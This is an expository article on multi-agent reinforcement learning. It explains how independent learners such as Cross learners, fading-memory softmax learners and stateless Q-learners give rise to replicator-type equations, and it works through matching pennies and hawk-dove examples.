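# Game dynamics among independent reinforcement learners in a shared environment

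## Background: learners, games and the replicator equation

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several machines or programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. In the simplest case, each learner adjusts its behaviour using only its own rewards. Those rewards depend on what all the learners do, so a learner that changes its behaviour also changes what the others have to learn. Game dynamics describes how the behaviour of such a group changes over time. Its best-known equation, the replicator equation, comes from biology, where it describes how competing types spread through a population.

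Two machines playing matching pennies are enough to show the difficulty. In each round, each machine picks heads or tails and then receives only its own reward, a number. The first machine receives 1 when the picks match and −1 when they differ, and the second receives the opposite. Neither machine has any representation of the game or of an opponent.

Suppose the second machine picks heads 70 per cent of the time. If the first machine picks heads, it earns 1 in 70 per cent of rounds and −1 in the rest, an average of 0.4, while tails averages −0.4. If the second machine drifts to 30 per cent heads, the two averages swap and tails becomes the better pick, although the payment rule is unchanged. Such a drift is likely, because once the first machine favours heads, the second machine, which earns when the two picks differ, does better with tails. Vidal, in *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, describes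 this as a moving target, since ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed set of examples and a learner among other learners has no such set. He adds that the target moves according to the other agents' learning rules, not at random, which is why there is some hope of writing down equations for it.

### Learners, payoffs and equilibrium

An *independent learner* is an agent that learns only from its own actions and rewards and has no model of the other agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents independent learning as the simplest multi-agent method: every agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. Much of the method's appeal is that it scales well. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, but each independent learner considers only its own five.

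This approach relies on an assumption that is usually false. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that treating the other learners as part of the environment is correct while their behaviour stays fixed, but incorrect once everyone is learning at the same time. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from the case of a single learner whose environment changes on its own. In the coin example, the environment apart from the machines never changes.

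Those surroundings are the *shared environment*, meaning whatever turns the actions of all the agents into a reward for each of them. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield call it the external environment and use "global environment" for everything that one agent faces, including the other agents. For the two machines, the shared environment is the rule that sets their rewards, which fits in a small table. The first number in each cell is the first machine's reward.

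| | Second picks heads | Second picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| First picks heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| First picks tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Splitting the table by recipient gives each learner a *payoff matrix*, which lists its reward for every combination of its own action (the row) and the other's action (the column):

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

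A learner's *choice probabilities* are the probabilities with which it currently picks each of its actions. The first learner's probabilities of heads and tails are $x=(x_1,x_2)$, and the second's are $y=(y_1,y_2)$. The *average reward* $R_i$ of the first learner's action $i$ is what that action earns on average given how the other learner currently behaves. It is the sum of the entries in row $i$ of $A$, each multiplied by the probability of the other learner's corresponding action, so $R_i=(Ay)_i$. Heads earns $y_1-y_2$ on average, which is the 0.4 found above when $y_1=0.7$. Similarly, the average reward of the second learner's action $j$ is $(Bx)_j$. Each learner's average rewards therefore depend on the other learner's choice probabilities and not its own.

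A learner's action probabilities can be represented as a point. With two actions, the probabilities sum to one, so a single number determines both, and the point lies on a line segment whose ends represent "always heads" and "always tails". With three actions, the point lies in a triangle. Each corner represents always taking one action, each edge represents never taking one of them, and the centre represents taking all three equally often. The segment, the triangle and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called simplices. The joint state of two learners combines one point from each learner's simplex. For the two coin machines, this gives a point in a square, and for two learners with three actions each, it gives a point in a four-dimensional space.

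A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choice probabilities such that no learner can gain by changing only its own. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both learners pick heads half of the time. If the second learner does this, heads and tails both earn the first learner zero on average, so it cannot gain by changing, and the same is true with the roles swapped. An equilibrium cannot have $y_1$ above one half, because the first learner would then do best by always picking heads, and the second would do best against that by always picking tails, which would make $y_1$ zero. A similar argument rules out $y_1$ below one half.

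### The replicator equation

The biological equation starts from counting. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, considered a population in which every individual uses one strategy for life and its offspring use the same one. Let $n_i$ be the number of individuals using strategy $i$, $N$ the total, and $s_i=n_i/N$ the share. If the users of strategy $i$ multiply at rate $r_i$, then $\dot n_i=r_in_i$, where the dot means change per unit of time. The whole population grows at the average rate $\bar r=\sum_i s_ir_i$. Differentiating the fraction $n_i/N$ gives

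$$\dot s_i=s_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

A share grows when its own growth rate exceeds the average. So far this is only arithmetic, and the game enters when the growth rate depends on whom an individual meets. If individuals meet at random and a payoff matrix $A$ gives the result of each meeting in extra offspring, then $r_i=(As)_i$ and

$$\dot s_i=s_i\,[(As)_i-s\cdot As],$$

where $s\cdot As$ is the average payoff in the population. This is the *replicator equation* for one population. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, credit Taylor and Jonker with introducing it into game theory and note that it had appeared earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks. They also list some properties that matter for everything built on it. The shares always sum to one. A strategy with share zero stays at zero, since there is nobody to reproduce it. And adding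 the same constant to every entry in a column of $A$ changes nothing, because only the comparison between strategies counts.

The hawk-dove game, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), illustrates the replicator equation. Two animals meet over a resource worth 2. Hawks fight, doves retreat from a fight, and two doves share the resource. When two hawks fight, the loser is injured and gets a payoff of −4. On average, a hawk gets −1 against a hawk and 2 against a dove, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 1 against a dove. When a fifth of the population are hawks, hawks average 1.4 and doves 0.8, so the hawks' share grows. When four fifths are hawks, hawks average −0.4 and doves 0.2, so the hawks' share shrinks. The two averages are equal when half the population are hawks.

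Matching pennies does not fit this mould, because its two sides have different jobs and different payoffs. A year after the paper with Jonker, Taylor, in *Evolutionarily stable strategies with two types of player*, treated games with two types of player, each with its own set of strategies, where the fitness of a strategy depends on the mix in both. His example was males and females in a model of mate desertion. With $x$ for the shares in one population and $y$ for those in the other, the equations become

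$$\dot x_i=x_i\,[(Ay)_i-x\cdot Ay],\qquad \dot y_j=y_j\,[(Bx)_j-y\cdot Bx].$$

Hofbauer and Sigmund's version has a transposed $B$ because they let the first player's action choose the row in both matrices. With two populations instead of one, the payoffs in each population depend on the shares in the other. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) point out in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* that the one-population equation suits the special case in which both players must use the same strategy, as when two statistically identical players are repeatedly drawn from one pool. Modelling two fixed players who each develop their own strategy requires the coupled pair of equations.

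We can work through one step of that pair of equations for the coin game. Suppose 60 per cent of the first population and 70 per cent of the second play heads, so $x_1=0.6$ and $y_1=0.7$. In the first population, heads earns 0.4 and tails earns −0.4, so the average is $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times(-0.4)=0.08$ and $\dot x_1=0.6\times(0.4-0.08)=0.192$. In the second, heads earns −0.2 and tails earns 0.2, so the average is −0.08 and $\dot y_1=0.7\times(-0.2+0.08)=-0.084$. Over a tenth of a unit of time, $x_1$ rises to about 0.619 and $y_1$ falls to about 0.692. The first population keeps moving towards heads until $y_1$ drops below one half, and then moves back towards tails.

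The result is only approximate because the equation describes smooth change, while the calculation took a discrete step. Taylor and Jonker gave a game with three strategies in which equal shares are a stable state of the smooth equation but not of the version with separate generations, essentially because each generation overshoots. Learners also update in discrete steps, so they can overshoot too.

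### From a population's share to a learner's probability

The arithmetic of that step does not require a population. If $x_1=0.6$ is the probability that a single machine picks heads, and fitness is its average reward, the same numbers describe a learner that becomes slightly more inclined to pick heads. This goes further than Taylor and Jonker, who kept the population but allowed two interpretations of its shares. The shares can count individuals who each stick to one strategy, or they can give the overall frequency of a strategy among individuals who all mix, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

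Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield call the connection with evolution formal. It calls for caution because a large population tries all its strategies at once, so the average payoff of each is present at every moment, while a single learner tries one action per round and receives 1 or −1 rather than an average such as 0.4. For $R_i$ to govern the learner's behaviour, many rounds have to pass while both learners' probabilities hardly change. Sato et al. therefore assume that adaptation is very slow compared with interaction, and accept that this assumption would be invalid for rapid adaptation.

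The factor $x_i$ in front of the bracket is a second concern. In biology it follows from reproduction, because twice as many parents have twice as many offspring. A learner has no offspring, so its probabilities change in proportion to their current size only if its learning rule makes them. Vidal objects that results about replicator dynamics do not carry over directly to multi-agent systems, since agents do not usually replicate and might, for instance, all switch to whatever did best in the last round. Hofbauer and Sigmund give evidence that the rule matters even within a population. If individuals copy a more successful neighbour with a probability proportional to the gain they expect from switching, the replicator equation results. If they always copy a neighbour who is more successful, the result is a different equation, in which a strategy grows when its payoff exceeds the median payoff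 instead of the mean. Vidal is therefore right to demand proof, and each learning rule needs its own.

### Players who know the game

Classical game theory, by contrast, usually assumes a great deal about the players. According to Vidal's summary, its most common assumptions are that they are rational, have common knowledge of the payoffs (everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on), and can follow the reasoning a mathematician would use to solve the game. Two such players could work out the half-and-half solution of matching pennies before the first round.

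An independent learner never has the payoff matrices $A$ and $B$. In the model of Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, the agents do not know whether they are playing a game, how many other agents there are, or whether any exist. The matrices are part of an outside observer's description of the group. An observer with both matrices and both sets of probabilities can check whether the learners are at a Nash equilibrium, but the learners cannot. Whether they ever reach one depends on how their probabilities change over time, which the definition of equilibrium does not describe.

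The contrast is more in usual practice than in principle. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that John Nash sketched a "mass action" interpretation of his equilibrium, close to the later evolutionary one, in an unpublished section of his thesis.

### How learning theory met the replicator equation

The proof needed to answer Vidal's objection came from economics. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) applied to a game a learning model developed in the 1950s by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller. In a continuous-time limit, the model converges to the replicator dynamics, which gave evolutionary game theory what they called a "non-biological interpretation". This result depends on certain conditions. In the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin say that when these fail, the replicator process still plays an important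 part in the limit, but so does probability matching. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the limit in its now familiar form for a simple rule called Cross learning: as the size of each update shrinks to zero, the path of two such learners converges to the path of the two-population equations.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer relied on that link in 2002, when they used the coupled equations to study two learners playing rock–paper–scissors and found chaotic motion. Sato and Crutchfield set out the theory behind the model the same year, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*. Starting from agents that keep a record of past rewards, they derived replicator equations with an extra term for the fading of that record. These reduce to the two-population equations when neither agent forgets anything and both respond to their records with equal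 strength. With Akiyama, they later extended the derivation to any number of agents. Tuyls and colleagues brought in Q-learning, a widely used rule that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) traces this line of research through to models in which the agents' actions also change the state of the environment.

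All these derivations take a limit or an average, whereas an actual machine updates in steps of finite size, learns from one reward at a time and gets no information about what the other action would have earned. This raises the question of when equations of this form describe learners that have no model of the game.

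## Writing down what each learner observes, remembers and does

Whether replicator-type equations describe a group of learners depends first on how each one learns. A learning rule specifies what the learner observes after a round, what it stores, and how it uses the stored numbers to make its next choice. A modeller can read the rule from the code if the learner is software, but any rule for a person or an animal is a hypothesis. Three rules recur in work on these equations: Cross learning, a fading memory with a softmax choice, and Q-learning.

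### Cross learning

Cross learning stores nothing except the choice probabilities. Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, developed it in a study of firms and markets. If the learner takes action $i$ and receives reward $r$, it makes the changes

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\eta\,r\,(1-x_i),\qquad x_j\leftarrow x_j-\eta\,r\,x_j\quad\text{for every other action }j,$$

where the arrow means "becomes" and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, the size of one update. The learner moves a fraction $\eta r$ of the way towards always taking the action it has just taken. With $\eta=0.1$, a reward of 1 raises a probability of 0.5 by $0.1\times1\times0.5$, to 0.55, and the probability of the alternative falls to 0.45. A reward of 0.5 would have raised it only to 0.525.

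Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* that the formula works only if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a machine with a 0.05 probability of heads picked heads and received −1, the rule would give heads a probability of −0.045. For the coin machines, the modeller can count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The machines then change their probabilities only after a win.

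At $\eta=0$ the learner never changes. At $\eta=1$, which is Cross's original version, a single reward of 1 raises the probability of the chosen action to 1, so the learner never tries anything else. With small values, many rounds contribute to the result. Bloembergen and colleagues used 0.001 in their simulations.

Cross learning does not explicitly compare actions. Suppose heads always gives a reward of 0.6 and tails always gives 0.5. Each action becomes more likely whenever the learner takes it, even though tails is the worse choice. Heads becomes more likely in the long run only because its increases are larger.

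### A fading memory with a softmax choice

The learner in Sato and Crutchfield's model keeps a remembered value $Q_i$ for each action, starting from zero. An update with reward $r$ is

$$Q_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i+r.$$

The *memory-loss rate* $\alpha$ is the fraction of the old value that disappears at each update. At $\alpha=0$ memory is perfect, and $Q_i$ is the sum of all rewards credited to the action. At $\alpha=0.1$ a past reward loses half its weight in about seven updates. An action that earns 1 at every update then approaches a remembered value of 10. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, only the latest reward counts.

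The learner then chooses by the *softmax rule*, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled remembered value:

$$x_i=\frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the *choice sensitivity*, meaning how strongly the remembered rewards affect the choice. Suppose two actions both have a remembered value of zero, so each has probability 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, if the value of the first action rises to 1, its probability becomes $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+1)$, or about 0.62. Only differences between values matter, so adding 10 to both would not change the probabilities. Rewards can therefore be negative or larger than 1, which Cross learning does not allow.

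At $\beta=0$ the learner ignores its memory and picks every action equally often. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the probability that it picks the action with the highest value approaches one. At any finite $\beta$ every action has a nonzero probability, because an exponential is never zero. Sato and Crutchfield give each agent its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a learner that forgets can play against one with perfect memory.

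The formula in their 2002 paper does not show what happens to the actions the learner did not take. In 2004, Sato and colleagues added a marker that equals 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. Under that rule, every action's value fades, but only the chosen action's value gains the new reward.

### Stateless Q-learning

In its general form, Q-learning keeps a value for each action in each situation, or state, and includes an estimate of future rewards. Two machines that play the same matrix game over and over are always in the same situation. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, therefore use a stateless version without the future term:

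$$Q_i\leftarrow Q_i+\eta\,(r-Q_i),\qquad x_i=\frac{e^{Q_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q_k/T}}.$$

Each update moves the value a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the latest reward, so $Q_i$ is a running average and stays on the same scale as the rewards. The value never changes if $\eta=0$ and equals the latest reward if $\eta=1$. The *temperature* $T$ sets how random the choices are. When $T$ is near zero, the learner almost always takes the action with the highest value, and when $T$ is very high, it chooses almost evenly among the actions.

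With $\eta=0.1$ and $T=0.2$, a reward of 1 raises a value from 0 to 0.1. If the other action's value is zero, the new probability is $e^{0.1/0.2}/(e^{0.1/0.2}+1)$, which is again about 0.62. This matches the fading memory exactly, and the match continues at later updates. After a second reward of 1, the running average is 0.19 and a fading memory with $\alpha=0.1$ is 1.9, so the exponents $0.19/0.2$ and $0.5\times1.9$ are equal.

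To see why, divide the Q-learning update by $\eta$ and write $M_i$ for $Q_i/\eta$. The update becomes $M_i\leftarrow(1-\eta)M_i+r$, which is the fading memory with $\alpha=\eta$. The exponent $Q_i/T$ becomes $(\eta/T)M_i$, so

$$\alpha=\eta,\qquad \beta=\frac{\eta}{T},\qquad T=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point in general terms, that summed and averaged memories are equivalent once the modeller rescales either the values or the choice sensitivity by $\alpha$.

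The correspondence requires *full updating*, in which the learner revises the value of every action at each update, including actions it did not take. Without it, Q-learning leaves the running average for an untaken action unchanged, while the 2004 memory rule shrinks that action's value towards zero. At $\alpha=0.1$, the value under the memory rule shrinks to about 35 per cent of its starting size after ten updates.

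Perfect memory, $\alpha=0$, corresponds to the limit of Q-learning in which the learning rate $\eta$ and the temperature both approach zero while their ratio stays at $\beta$. The limit is needed because a Q-learner with $\eta=0$ learns nothing.

### Why forgetting acts like exploration

Exploration means taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. A Q-learner explores because its programmer has set a temperature above zero. A learner with a fading memory ends up exploring in much the same way without such a setting.

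Suppose a learner's remembered values are 4 for heads and 0 for tails, with $\beta=0.5$. It picks heads with probability 0.88. If $\alpha=0.25$ and no new rewards arrive, the value for heads falls to 3 and then to 2.25, and the probability of heads falls to 0.82 and then to 0.75. Fading shrinks all the values by the same factor, so the gaps between them shrink too. The softmax rule turns smaller gaps into more even choices, an effect that new rewards counteract.

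The balance between the two depends only on $\alpha/\beta$, the temperature. If the second coin machine keeps picking heads 70 per cent of the time, the first machine's average reward is 0.4 for heads and −0.4 for tails. Under full updating, with these averages as the rewards, its remembered values settle at $0.4/\alpha$ and $-0.4/\alpha$. With $\beta=0.5$, the first machine ends up picking heads 98 per cent of the time when $\alpha=0.1$ and 69 per cent when $\alpha=0.5$.

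Learners with the same ratio can forget and respond to rewards at different speeds. A learner with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.05$ also settles at 98 per cent, but it takes about 69 updates to forget half of a past reward instead of seven. From an even start, one reward of 1 raises its probability of choosing the rewarded action only to 0.51. A modeller who knows only where a learner settles can therefore estimate its temperature, but not its memory-loss rate.

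Pangallo and colleagues call $\alpha/\beta$ "irrationality", since a high value keeps the learner from settling on the better action. The label is fair if the other player's strategy is fixed, but less so if it is changing, because old rewards then reflect outdated behaviour and forgetting them may be reasonable.

### Received and forgone rewards

A *received reward* is what the learner earned from the action it took. A *forgone reward* is what another action would have earned in the same round. The rules differ in which of these rewards the learner must observe.

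| Rule | What the learner stores | What it must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Cross learning | its choice probabilities | its own action and reward, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Fading memory, chosen action only | a fading total for each action | its own action and reward |
| Q-learning, chosen action only | a running average for each action | its own action and reward |
| Fading memory or Q-learning with full updating | the same values as above | a reward for every action, taken or not |

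A machine that picks tails and loses receives −1. To update heads as well, it needs the payoff that heads would have earned. Sometimes the environment reveals this, as when a gambler who bet on one horse sees how the others finished. A learner could also work it out from the other machine's pick and its own payoff matrix, but an independent learner has no payoff matrix.

A learner can also use only the rewards it receives. It keeps its choice probabilities fixed for a *batch* of rounds, tries every action, averages each action's rewards, and then updates all the values together. Kianercy and Galstyan assume this procedure, which keeps the learner independent as long as it plays every action often enough in each batch to get a usable average.

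Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, makes the stronger assumption. His players also update in batches, but each action's value grows by the average reward the player would have earned by using it in every round of the batch. He says this corresponds to reinforcement learning with known forgone payoffs and is equivalent to weighted fictitious play, a form of *belief learning*. A belief learner forecasts what the other player will do and responds to the forecast. In weighted fictitious play, the forecast comes from a tally of the other player's past actions, with recent ones counting for more.

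A coin game illustrates the equivalence. Suppose the second machine picks heads, heads and then tails, and the first machine updates both its values after every round with $\alpha=0.1$. Its value for heads goes from 1 to 1.9 to 0.71, and its value for tails is always the negative of that. A belief learner whose counts fade at the same rate would have a tally of 1.71 for heads and 1 for tails. The difference, 0.71, equals the remembered value of heads. The tally implies a 63 per cent forecast of heads, so picking heads has an expected reward of 0.26, which is 0.71 divided by the total tally of 2.71. That total approaches 10 as rounds accumulate, so the remembered values approach 10 times the expected rewards.

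A learner with full updating can thus behave as if it had a model of its opponent, even if it stores only one number per action. If it receives the forgone rewards from outside, it is not strictly an independent learner, because it learns from more than its own rewards. Galla nevertheless arrives at the same replicator equations with memory loss as Sato and Crutchfield, so one cannot tell from the equations alone what the learners could observe.

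*Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) introduced a weight $\delta$ on forgone rewards. In the summed form that Pangallo and colleagues use, the learner adds the full received reward to the chosen action's value, and $\delta$ times the forgone reward to every other action's value. Setting $\delta=0$ gives learning from received rewards only, $\delta=1$ gives full updating, and values in between give intermediate cases. Suppose the first machine starts from zero, picks heads and loses, so that it receives −1 and forgoes 1. With $\beta=0.5$, its probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.38 if $\delta=0$, to 0.32 if $\delta=0.5$, and to 0.27 if $\delta=1$. Cross learning lies outside this family. It is a Bush–Mosteller type of rule, and *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) notes that such rules differ from the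 $\delta=0$ case.

### Choosing a rule for people, animals or software

Camerer and Ho fitted their model to part of the data from three sets of experiments with people and used it to predict the rest. The estimates of $\delta$ were generally around 0.5, between pure reinforcement and pure belief learning, and statistical tests generally rejected both extremes. Belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, as in matching pennies.

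Other results for games of this kind suggest that people learn from the rewards they receive. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Functional EWA*, compared theories on ten games and found that one type of reinforcement learning predicted well in games whose equilibrium requires mixing, while belief learning fitted worst of the learning models. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, had people play games with four or six actions. The model that best explained their play weighted each action by its relative average payoff over time, which resembles the running average in Q-learning.

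A fixed $\delta$ may be too simple. The model in *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007) can change from weighted fictitious play to averaging reinforcement as people learn to ignore inferior forgone payoffs. People's choices also depend on what an experiment shows them. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, found that people who saw forgone rewards became much worse at making the choices that paid best in the long run, because the information drew attention to options with a short-term advantage. Anyone modelling human play should therefore check what the participants could see before assuming full updating.

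This evidence supports the equations only indirectly. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) justifies its learning rule on the grounds that Camerer and Ho's model fits human play well, and Pangallo and colleagues justify theirs similarly. Both then analyse a deterministic version, for which Pangallo and colleagues set $\delta=1$. The experiments support the wider family of rules, with $\delta$ closer to one half.

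For animals, the evidence in these sources concerns the choice step. Kianercy and Galstyan cite experiments in which monkeys playing a competitive game made decisions consistent with softmax choice over learned values. This supports the two value-based rules over Cross learning, but it does not show whether the values are fading totals or running averages. It is safer to assume that an animal learns only from the rewards it receives, unless it can see what the other options yielded.

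The case for Cross learning is more theoretical. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) studied decision makers with little prior information and little feedback, and asked which rules ensure that some aspect of performance improves from one period to the next. Many rules do, and all are related to the replicator dynamics. Cross learning is a simple rule of this type, which makes it a natural baseline when a modeller knows almost nothing about the learner except that it responds to rewards. But it has no exploration term, so it poorly describes a learner that keeps trying inferior actions.

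When the learners are software, the modeller usually doesn't need to guess how they learn. If the program runs Q-learning, the modeller should write down Q-learning, with the program's own learning rate and temperature. Standard Q-learning updates only the value of the action just taken, so a model that updates every action's value at each step describes a different program. Bloembergen and colleagues report that this difference can make the actual learning depart from the predicted path.

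## Deriving the joint equations and seeing where the game enters

The joint equations describe how the choice probabilities of a group of learners change over many rewards. Börgers and Sarin derive them from Cross learning in a few lines of algebra. Sato and Crutchfield start from the fading-memory rule and need more assumptions. Most of each derivation concerns a single learner, and the payoff matrix enters only at the end.

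### The expected change under Cross learning

Take a Cross learner whose current probability of action $i$ is $x_i$. With probability $x_i$ it takes action $i$, which earns $R_i$ on average, and $x_i$ then rises by $\eta R_i(1-x_i)$ on average. With probability $x_j$ it takes some other action $j$, and $x_i$ falls by $\eta R_jx_i$ on average. Weighting each change by its probability gives the expected change in one round:

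$$E[\Delta x_i]=x_i\,\eta R_i(1-x_i)-\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\,\eta R_jx_i .$$

Both parts contain $\eta x_i$. Taking it out leaves

$$E[\Delta x_i]=\eta x_i\Big[R_i-x_iR_i-\sum_{j\neq i}x_jR_j\Big]=\eta\,x_i\,(R_i-\bar R),\qquad \bar R=\sum_j x_jR_j .$$

Here $\bar R$ is the learner's average reward across all its actions. Apart from the factor $\eta$, this is the right-hand side of the replicator equation.

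Vidal wanted proof that the factor $x_i$ applies to learners, since they do not reproduce. Under Cross learning, the factor has two sources. The learner can reinforce action $i$ only in rounds when it takes that action, which happens with probability $x_i$. When it reinforces a different action, it reduces the probabilities of all the others by the same fraction, so action $i$ loses an amount proportional to $x_i$.

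The learner needs only its own reward and never calculates $R_i$ or $\bar R$. The comparison between them appears only when an observer averages over the possible outcomes of a round.

With the coin machines, the expected change in $x_1$ differs from the actual change in every round. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If the first machine picks heads with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7, heads earns the first machine 0.7 on average and tails 0.3, so its overall average is 0.54. With $\eta=0.001$, the expected change in $x_1$ is $0.001\times0.6\times(0.7-0.54)$, or 0.000096. In 42 per cent of rounds, the first machine wins with heads and $x_1$ rises by 0.0004. In 12 per cent, it wins with tails and $x_1$ falls by 0.0006. In the remaining rounds it loses and $x_1$ stays the same.

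### Letting the learning rate shrink

To get from expected changes to a smooth path, measure time as $t=\eta\times$ (number of rounds). One round then lasts $\eta$ units of time, and dividing the expected change by $\eta$ gives

$$\dot x_i=x_i\,(R_i-\bar R).$$

This is valid only if the random part of the changes averages out. If the two machines kept their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, then 1,000 rounds at $\eta=0.001$ would add an expected 0.096 to $x_1$, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Ten rounds at $\eta=0.1$ would have the same expected effect, but the standard deviation would be about 0.1, roughly as large as the expected change itself. In general, the number of rounds in a given stretch of time is proportional to $1/\eta$, and each round adds variance proportional to $\eta^2$, so the total variance shrinks in proportion to $\eta$.

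Norman (2023), in *Pigouvian Algorithmic Platform Design*, restates Börgers and Sarin's theorem for two firms whose pricing algorithms observe only their own strategy and profit. The learners and the equation start from the same point. As $\eta$ goes to zero and the number of rounds grows so that their product approaches a fixed time $t$, the probability that the learners are further than any chosen margin from the equation's solution at $t$ goes to zero. *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (2025) applies the same scaling to games whose state changes. It divides every update by $N$, multiplies the number of rounds by $N$, and obtains an equation that averages the update over the game's states.

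The theorem holds only for a fixed, finite $t$. Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, points out that at a constant learning rate Börgers and Sarin's learners eventually settle on a single action each, with probability one, whatever the game. They do so even in matching pennies, where the replicator equation has both sides cycling forever. A Cross learner whose probability of heads has reached 1 never tries tails again, and chance can carry it arbitrarily close to that point. Reducing $\eta$ delays the lock-in and keeps the equation accurate for longer, but at any given $\eta$ a long enough run departs from it. In Ianni's own model, the updates get smaller as rewards accumulate. Such learners can stay close to the replicator path indefinitely, with a probability approaching one, if they start near an equilibrium where each would lose by changing its action.

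### From a fading memory to a growth rate

The second derivation starts from remembered values, not probabilities. The learner plays a batch of $K$ rounds with fixed choice probabilities. In the version by Sato and colleagues, who write $T$ for this number, each round changes a remembered value by

$$\Delta Q_i=\frac1K\big[\delta_i r-\alpha Q_i\big],$$

where $\delta_i$ is the marker for the chosen action. Dividing by $K$ keeps the total change over a batch moderate however many rounds it contains.

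Three assumptions turn this into a differential equation. There must be many rounds per update, so that the law of large numbers lets averages replace individual rewards. Learning must be slow compared with play, so that one batch changes the values very little and their differences become derivatives. Sato and colleagues first let $K$ go to infinity while the batch keeps its duration, and then shrink the duration to zero. And the average for action $i$ must be an average per use, taken over the rounds in which the learner took action $i$ and not over all rounds. The result is

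$$\dot Q_i=R_i-\alpha Q_i .$$

A constant average reward of 0.4 therefore pulls the value towards $0.4/\alpha$, as in the earlier example.

The next step is to differentiate the softmax rule. Its logarithm is

$$\log x_i=\beta Q_i-\log\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}.$$

The derivative of $\log x_i$ is $\dot x_i/x_i$, the growth rate of the probability. The derivative of the last term is $\beta\sum_k x_k\dot Q_k$, because differentiating the sum of exponentials and dividing by that sum weights each $\dot Q_k$ by its softmax probability. So

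$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=\beta\Big(\dot Q_i-\sum_k x_k\dot Q_k\Big).$$

In this learner, the proportionality to $x_i$ comes from the exponential. A given increase in $Q_i$ multiplies the weight of action $i$ by a fixed factor, so the absolute change is larger when the weight is larger.

Inserting the equation for $\dot Q_i$ gives

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=\beta(R_i-\bar R)-\alpha\Big(\beta Q_i-\sum_k x_k\,\beta Q_k\Big).$$

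The remembered values are still there, but the softmax rule can eliminate them. It implies that $\beta Q_i$ equals $\log x_i$ plus a term that is the same for every action. That common term cancels, because the bracket compares one action with the average. What remains is

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=\beta(R_i-\bar R)+\alpha(-\log x_i-H),\qquad H=-\sum_k x_k\log x_k .$$

The learner's history now affects its next step only through its current probabilities $x$, so an observer who knows $x$, the average rewards and the two parameters can predict how $x$ will change.

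### What the two terms do

The first term is the replicator term, with speed $\beta$, which favours actions that earn more than the learner's overall average.

The second term contains no rewards. The quantity $-\log x_i$, called self-information in information theory, measures how surprising it would be to see the learner take action $i$. $H$ is the average of this surprise, the *entropy* of the choice probabilities, and is largest when all actions are equally likely. The term pushes up the probability of any action that is more surprising than average. For two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the surprises are 0.105 and 2.303 and the entropy is 0.325. Memory loss alone would make the rare action grow at a rate of $1.98\alpha$ and the common one shrink at $0.22\alpha$. When both probabilities are 0.5, the term is zero.

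Comparing two actions makes the balance easier to see. Subtracting the equation for action $j$ from the one for action $i$ removes both averages:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_i}{x_j}=\beta(R_i-R_j)-\alpha\log\frac{x_i}{x_j}.$$

The difference in reward pushes the log-ratio of the two probabilities away from zero, and forgetting pulls it back toward zero at rate $\alpha$. Sato and Crutchfield run their simulations with log-ratios like these, which are numerically more stable than the probabilities.

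Sato and colleagues illustrate the balance with one learner that has three actions and fixed average rewards of about 0.33, −1.17 and 0.83. With $\beta=0.1$ and perfect memory, it ends up always taking the third action. With the same $\beta$ and $\alpha=0.3$, the equation predicts that it will settle into taking the three actions about 36, 22 and 42 per cent of the time, so it favours the best action but still sometimes takes the worst.

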